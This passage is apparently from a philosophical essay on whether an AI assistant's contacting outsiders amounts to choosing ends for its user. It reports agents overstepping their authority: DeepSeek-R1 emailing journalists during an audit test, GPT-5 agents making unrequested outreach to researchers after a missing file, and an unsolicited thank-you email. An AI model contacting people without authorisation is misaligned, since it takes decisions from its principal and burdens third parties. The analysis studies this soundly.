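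The objection shows that the fourth premise is false as stated. Work can serve a purpose that isn't its end, such as earning the worker money. The newcomer's idea of a good outcome also doesn't automatically replace the principal's. Social services may close their file satisfied, and the woman can still call it a disaster because her father hated every minute.

Still, it may be little comfort to the woman that the assistant only lost control of her end and didn't set a new one, because it gave someone else the power to decide a question she would have wanted to decide herself. A club secretary who appoints the judge for a flower show doesn't choose the winner, but the members would be right to object if he had no authority to appoint anyone. The same reasoning would leave the decision to call social services to the woman, at least when there is time to ask her, because social services can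 act on their own view of her father's good without her agreement. The neighbour can't, so there is much less reason to leave the decision to involve the neighbour to her.

### Choosing somebody for her aims

The secretary may have appointed the judge because she was free that Saturday, or because she adores dahlias. Defenders of the argument can reply that in cases like the second, her aims are part of his plan rather than a side effect, because he chose her for them.

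The feelings of the person chosen are part of the chooser's plan, but perhaps only as a means. Someone choosing a judge for a club's dahlia show may worry that the exhibitors will quarrel, and think an enthusiastic judge will keep everyone cheerful. If the club cancelled the show, he wouldn't care whether she loved dahlias. Similarly, an assistant arranging help for a father might choose a neighbour because she is fond of him and will stay to talk, which should stop him getting up too soon. Her fondness is part of its plan only as a way of getting him through the week.

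The reply works in two other kinds of case. In one, the agent wants the recipient's purpose achieved for its own sake. If the secretary simply wants dahlias to win, he has added an end to the job of running a flower show. An assistant also adds an end if it picks the estranged daughter because she longs for a reconciliation and it would like to see one. The shopping agent does the same if it buys from the more expensive seller because that seller campaigns against animal cruelty.

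In the other kind of case, the principal's end is vague and the agent uses the recipient to make it definite. Under the club's rules, the prize goes to the best flower, with no definition of "best". If the secretary thinks bold colour makes a flower good and picks the judge who agrees with him, he has largely decided what "best" means, even though the judge awards the prize. Similarly, the woman may have asked the assistant only for "help". If it decides that her father's safety matters more than his independence, and rings social services because they will agree, it has made her end definite in the same way. If she had already said that safety came first, the same call would be a means to her end.

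The drug company's auditing agent was in a similar position, since its instructions mentioned integrity, transparency and public welfare without ranking them. In that role, DeepSeek-R1 emailed journalists. The email is consistent with two explanations. DeepSeek-R1 may have sent it because publicity seemed the quickest way to protect patients, or because its aim was to expose the company, whatever happened to the patients.

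A further experiment could help to distinguish an agent whose only goal is to protect patients from one whose goal is to expose the company. Petri's auditing model can invent the results of the agent's actions, so it could have the compliance officer reply within a minute, with convincing proof, that the company has stopped the trial and given the FDA all the data. The first agent would then have little reason to write to the newspapers, while the second would write anyway. An agent that was merely continuing the story might also write, so the experimenters would need another version, in which the company had nothing to hide, to detect this.

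## The case for treating contact as an ordinary step

Most of the contact people want from an assistant is more routine than emailing a newspaper about a drug trial. The assistant phones a restaurant, asks a shop whether it has something in stock, or tells a hotel that a guest will arrive late. Someone who starts from these cases will find it odd to call contacting a person a choice of ends. On this opposing view, it is a step in a plan, and an agent should decide on it as it would on any other step.

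Three good arguments support this view. Much contact is routine, and the people who receive it have invited it. A capable agent can work out how its principal would weigh the burden on others, so it applies her values. Buying, driving and publishing also burden strangers, yet nobody thinks a driver sets a new end by taking the main road.

### The restaurant call

Suppose the woman wants to take her father out to dinner the week before his operation. She asks her assistant to find a table on Thursday for six people, one of whom is allergic to nuts. The online menu doesn't mention nuts, so the assistant phones the restaurant to ask.

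This call has all four features of contact. It obliges someone to check with the kitchen, and it takes a minute of that person's evening that nobody can give back. The assistant speaks for the woman, and the staff never agreed to this particular call. But the restaurant pays people to answer such questions, and it would much rather take the call than have a customer need an ambulance.

Contact may not even be what makes the hard cases hard. The letter to the estranged daughter is a problem because the family has fallen out and the father may want to keep his operation private. The assistant could do the same damage without writing to anyone, by putting "Dad in hospital" in an online calendar that the daughter can still see. Whether an action involves contact may therefore be a poor guide to the harm it could do.

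Much of this is correct. The restaurant implicitly invites questions about its food, and the assistant can rely on that fact among others. Together, the goal and the facts establish that it should call. So for many everyday calls, the assigned goal does not leave the agent to weigh the downsides for itself.

The agent still has to judge whether a call is routine. Suppose the estranged daughter manages the restaurant. Booking the table in her father's name would tell her that the family is having dinner without her. The phone number and the question about nuts are the same, but the call is no longer routine, and an assistant that knows who works there should check with the woman first. Contact carries this risk more often than catching a bus does, because the person who answers may have a history with the principal.

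### Applying somebody else's values

Suppose the assistant can read six years of the woman's email. She pays people promptly, turns down favours from friends, and hasn't written to her sister in all that time. The assistant can fairly guess that she would rather pay a carer than ask the neighbour. It is predicting how she would weigh the neighbour's evening against the carer's fee, not weighing them itself, and its prediction can be true or false. On this argument, an assistant that applies the woman's values isn't making a value judgment of its own, just as an interpreter who translates an insult isn't insulting anybody. As AI systems get better at predicting what people want, they should need to make fewer value judgments.

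This argument succeeds where the evidence about the principal is good, but her values can't settle every case. If she doesn't care about other people's time, an assistant that acts on a perfect prediction of what she wants will ring the neighbour at midnight. A decent assistant would refuse out of consideration for the neighbour, which it can't get from her values.

The guess may also be wrong, so the assistant has to decide how sure to be before acting. Philosophers of science have argued about a very similar decision for more than seventy years.

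### How sure is sure enough

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

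Rudner's opponents admitted that scientists use values when they choose what to study, but they placed that choice outside science proper. Rudner found a value judgment inside an inquiry whose question was already fixed. If his argument is right, this judgment is another example of a value-laden choice that sets no end.

The assistant's guess about the woman works the same way. Let *p* be the probability that she would approve of a contact, *g* the good the contact does if she would, and *l* the harm it does if she wouldn't. If doing nothing is worth 0, contact is worthwhile when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

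- **Phoning the restaurant:** if *g* is 10 and *l* is 1, the assistant should ring when *p* is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.
- **Writing to the daughter:** if *g* is 10 and *l* is 40, it should write only when *p* is above 40 ÷ 50, or 80%.

The assistant could be 70% sure that the woman would approve of either action, yet it should ring the restaurant and not write the letter. To act on a prediction of her wishes, it also needs some view of how much harm a mistake would do.

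A defender of the ordinary-step view can answer that the assistant should predict those numbers too, since the woman has her own idea of how careful it should be. An assistant that knows her well might predict them fairly accurately. But it could also be wrong about how careful she wants it to be, and it would again have to decide whether its prediction was good enough.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. This is attractive because a hospital and a paint factory could use the same figure for the same chemical, and each could decide how much risk to run.

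Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so has already made a value judgment. This doesn't follow, because people can be 60% confident of rain without first accepting a statement about their own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of the defence concerns the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. They may, for instance, have to reduce a page of uncertain findings to a sentence for a minister.

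### A list instead of a letter

The assistant can follow Jeffrey's advice without contacting anyone, by listing the people it could contact and letting the woman choose. The list might be an agency carer, the neighbour, her sister and social services. She could cross out two of them in a few seconds, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess how she feels about her sister.

But somebody has to draw up the list. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) used studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that scientists make value judgments before they accept a hypothesis, because the consequences of error also matter when they choose methods, characterise data and interpret results. For example, somebody has to decide whether to count a borderline tissue sample as a tumour before anyone can calculate a risk of cancer. A reader who sees only the final figure won't know how many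 borderline samples the scientists counted as tumours.

An assistant makes similar decisions before the woman sees the list. It can't include everyone in her address book, so it might leave out a cousin because he lives forty miles away. It can describe the same person as "your sister" or as "a relative who might be free". It also has to decide how much to find out first. To write "free on Friday" next to the neighbour's name, it has to ask the neighbour, which means making the contact that the list was meant to avoid.

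So drawing up the list does involve choosing whom to include. This usually matters less than contacting people, because the neighbour loses nothing by being on a list and the woman can add the cousin herself. But the woman can't add something she has never heard of, such as a charity whose volunteers sit with people after an operation.

An assistant can also set an end by offering a list. Suppose the woman has asked only for "help", and nobody has said what her father needs. The assistant sends her the names of five nursing agencies, and she picks one. The assistant has decided that help means nursing and left her to choose only the agency, and she may not have noticed that there was anything else to decide.

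The assistant can easily remedy this by adding a line such as "I only looked at nursing. Would he also like some company?" Rudner similarly recommended that scientists be precise about the value judgments in their work, because pretending not to make them only leaves them unexamined.

### What agents did when a page was missing

The argument from prediction is about a good agent that can tell what its principal would want. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how current agents behave when they encounter a harmless fault in a simple task. In the largest part of the experiment, they copied the websites of ten researchers who had published at NeurIPS, an AI conference. They asked agents to analyse a data file on one of these sites, but the file's address returned a "404" error, the usual message for a missing page.

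Four agent systems, all running OpenAI's GPT-5, did this task 120 times each. An agent system is the software that runs a model and gives it tools. The agents could use most of the internet, but their email tool only simulated sending. When Jha and colleagues later checked the network traffic, they found no unauthorised contact with real outsiders.

They counted outreach of medium or high severity 113 times in these 480 runs. The counts differed greatly between systems, and two of the other faults they tested produced a different pattern.

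| Agent system | Missing web page (120 runs) | Missing file on the computer (18 runs) | "Too many requests" error from a website (18 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Codex | 40 | 1 | 7 |
| HAL | 65 | 15 | 8 |
| Magentic-One | 8 | 1 | 6 |

These numbers don't show how many emails the agents sent, because the category also includes preparing a message and collecting contact details for one. An unsent draft counts as medium severity and an unsolicited request for access that the agent sent counts as high, but the published table adds the two together.

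The category covers only outreach "without explicit need or authorization", so it already excludes anything that Jha and colleagues would call an ordinary step. Defenders of the ordinary-step view might draw that line elsewhere. In one run, Magentic-One kept getting a "too many requests" error when it tried to open a file. It searched for other copies, then opened the site owner's CV through another service and found an email address there. It wrote to ask for a working link or a copy, and for details of the data and its licence. A student who couldn't open a file on a researcher's website might well write to the researcher too, and the researcher would probably be glad to know.

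But the user might not want the researcher to know. She could be reviewing the researcher's work anonymously, or planning to criticise it. Her request, "Please analyze the data", doesn't show whether she would object. The agent sent the email anyway, then kept looking for the file in the researcher's public code.

The four systems used the same model and had the same requests, but the number of cases in which they approached the researcher ranged from 0 to 65. This suggests that the request and the facts alone didn't determine whether to approach the researcher. The spread doesn't show that GPT-5 weighed the researcher's interests differently in each system, because the systems also have different tools and default settings. Claw Code was capable of outreach, as its five cases with the missing local file show.

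The experiment is not a fair test of the best agents, because the agents it tested had no old emails from which to learn about the user. One result favours the ordinary-step view. In 406 successful runs without a fault, Jha and colleagues found only one instance of medium severity and none of high severity across the thirteen kinds of bad behaviour they tracked. Agents that look for a person mainly when they can't find a file are probably trying to get the file, so contacting the person looks like a means to that end.

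### What users complain about

An agent that knows nothing about a particular user could still learn what users generally expect. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected, and sorted them into 23 categories.

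None of the categories is about contacting outsiders. The closest one, taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, accounts for 4.2% of the reports. The opposite complaint, that the agent asked when it should have proceeded, accounts for 1.2%.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was from 1 to 5. Unnecessary questions scored an average of 1.93, significantly lower than the other failures. Users considered failing to ask before a consequential step both severe and hard to notice. This supports asking when in doubt, because people seem to mind a needless question less than a consequential step taken without asking.

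But the evidence is thin. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and the posts came largely from communities interested in coding, where an agent is more likely to overwrite a file than to contact another person. The Reddit percentages also don't show how often each problem occurs, since they were unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it.

Users sometimes complain that an agent won't contact people. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one user's objection that an agent claimed it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. That user presumably saw sending an email as an ordinary step.

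But all these people are principals. Rob Pike couldn't have reported the thank-you email he received as a failure of this kind, because he hadn't given an agent a task. A study of users can show when they want an agent to ask them first, but not when other people would rather it didn't contact them.

### Buying, driving and publishing

The remaining argument doesn't depend on how well an agent predicts anyone's wishes. Suppose a human assistant drives across town to fetch the father's medicine, buys the last box in the shop, and posts a review from the woman's account saying the entrance is too steep for a wheelchair. Driving exposes pedestrians to a risk they never agreed to, and he can't undo the harm if he hits one. Buying the last box obliges the shop to hand it over and leaves the next customer without one. Readers will take the review as the woman's opinion, and the shopkeeper may feel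 he has to answer it.

Together, these acts have all the features that supposedly make outreach a choice of ends. If those features were enough, the assistant would already have been setting ends when he started the car. Nobody believes that, so the features don't show that outreach sets ends.

A letter to the neighbour singles her out and calls for a response, whereas a driver endangers whoever happens to be on the road. This helps explain why people can take a request personally when they don't take traffic personally. But the difference is in how the burden reaches people, and the agent's aim may be the same in both cases.

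A better answer is that other people have already settled much of what a driver would otherwise have to weigh. Speed limits, licensing and compulsory insurance mean he doesn't have to work out for himself how to trade a child's safety against ten minutes of his own time. Similarly, shops have prices and return policies, and publishers have libel law. No comparable rules cover writing to somebody's estranged daughter, so the assistant has to do most of the weighing itself.

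This answer explains why outreach often requires value judgments that driving doesn't, and why the restaurant call is an exception, since custom has already settled most of those judgments. It also suggests that some contact by AI agents will become more routine as people develop conventions for it. But it doesn't show that outreach sets ends. A driver in a village without speed limits would have to judge for himself how fast to go, but his end would still be only to fetch the medicine.

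Buying and publishing sometimes set ends, so comparing outreach to them doesn't prove that outreach never does. If a father asks his assistant to get his nine-year-old "something nice" for her birthday, and it buys a violin and pays for a year of lessons, it has decided a good deal about what is nice for her, whether it dealt with a person or a website. Anyone who accepts this about the violin should accept that an agent could do the same by choosing whom to write to.

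### Six cases

The six contacts below are ordered by Rudner's measure, which is how serious it would be if the agent were wrong, from least to most serious. The order is rough, and people could reasonably swap some neighbouring rows. The columns apply the ranking, success and pursuit tests.

| Contact | Do the goal and the facts settle whether to make it? | Does it settle what counts as success? | Does the agent pursue a further end? |
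|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phoning a restaurant to ask about nuts | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Asking a care agency who is free, once the hospital has said what the father needs | Yes, though perhaps not which carer to book | No | No |
| 3. Emailing a researcher about a missing data file | No | No | No, if it would stop once the user supplied the file |
| 4. Thanking a famous programmer as an act of kindness | No | Yes, by choosing that kind of recipient | Nothing suggests it |
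| 5. Asking the neighbour to look in on Friday | No, unless the assistant knows how the woman feels about asking favours and what the neighbour would mind | No, if the father already needs somebody to check on him | No, if another visitor would do |
| 6. Writing to the estranged daughter | No, unless the woman and her father have said whether she may know | Only if the assistant has decided that "help" means help from his family | Only if it would go on seeking a reconciliation after finding a carer |

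The view that contact is an ordinary step is right about the first case and nearly right about the second. The researcher's case is the first that requires the agent to make a value judgment about whether to write at all, because the user didn't say in the request how much they mind being noticed.

Some of the contacts that matter most don't set ends. The thank-you email sets an end more clearly than any other contact on the list, but a recipient can usually delete it and forget about it. Asking the neighbour is only a way of getting somebody to check on the father, but if she feels put upon, the two of them may be awkward with each other for years. The woman has more reason to want a say about the neighbour than the Village's organisers had about which programmer to thank.
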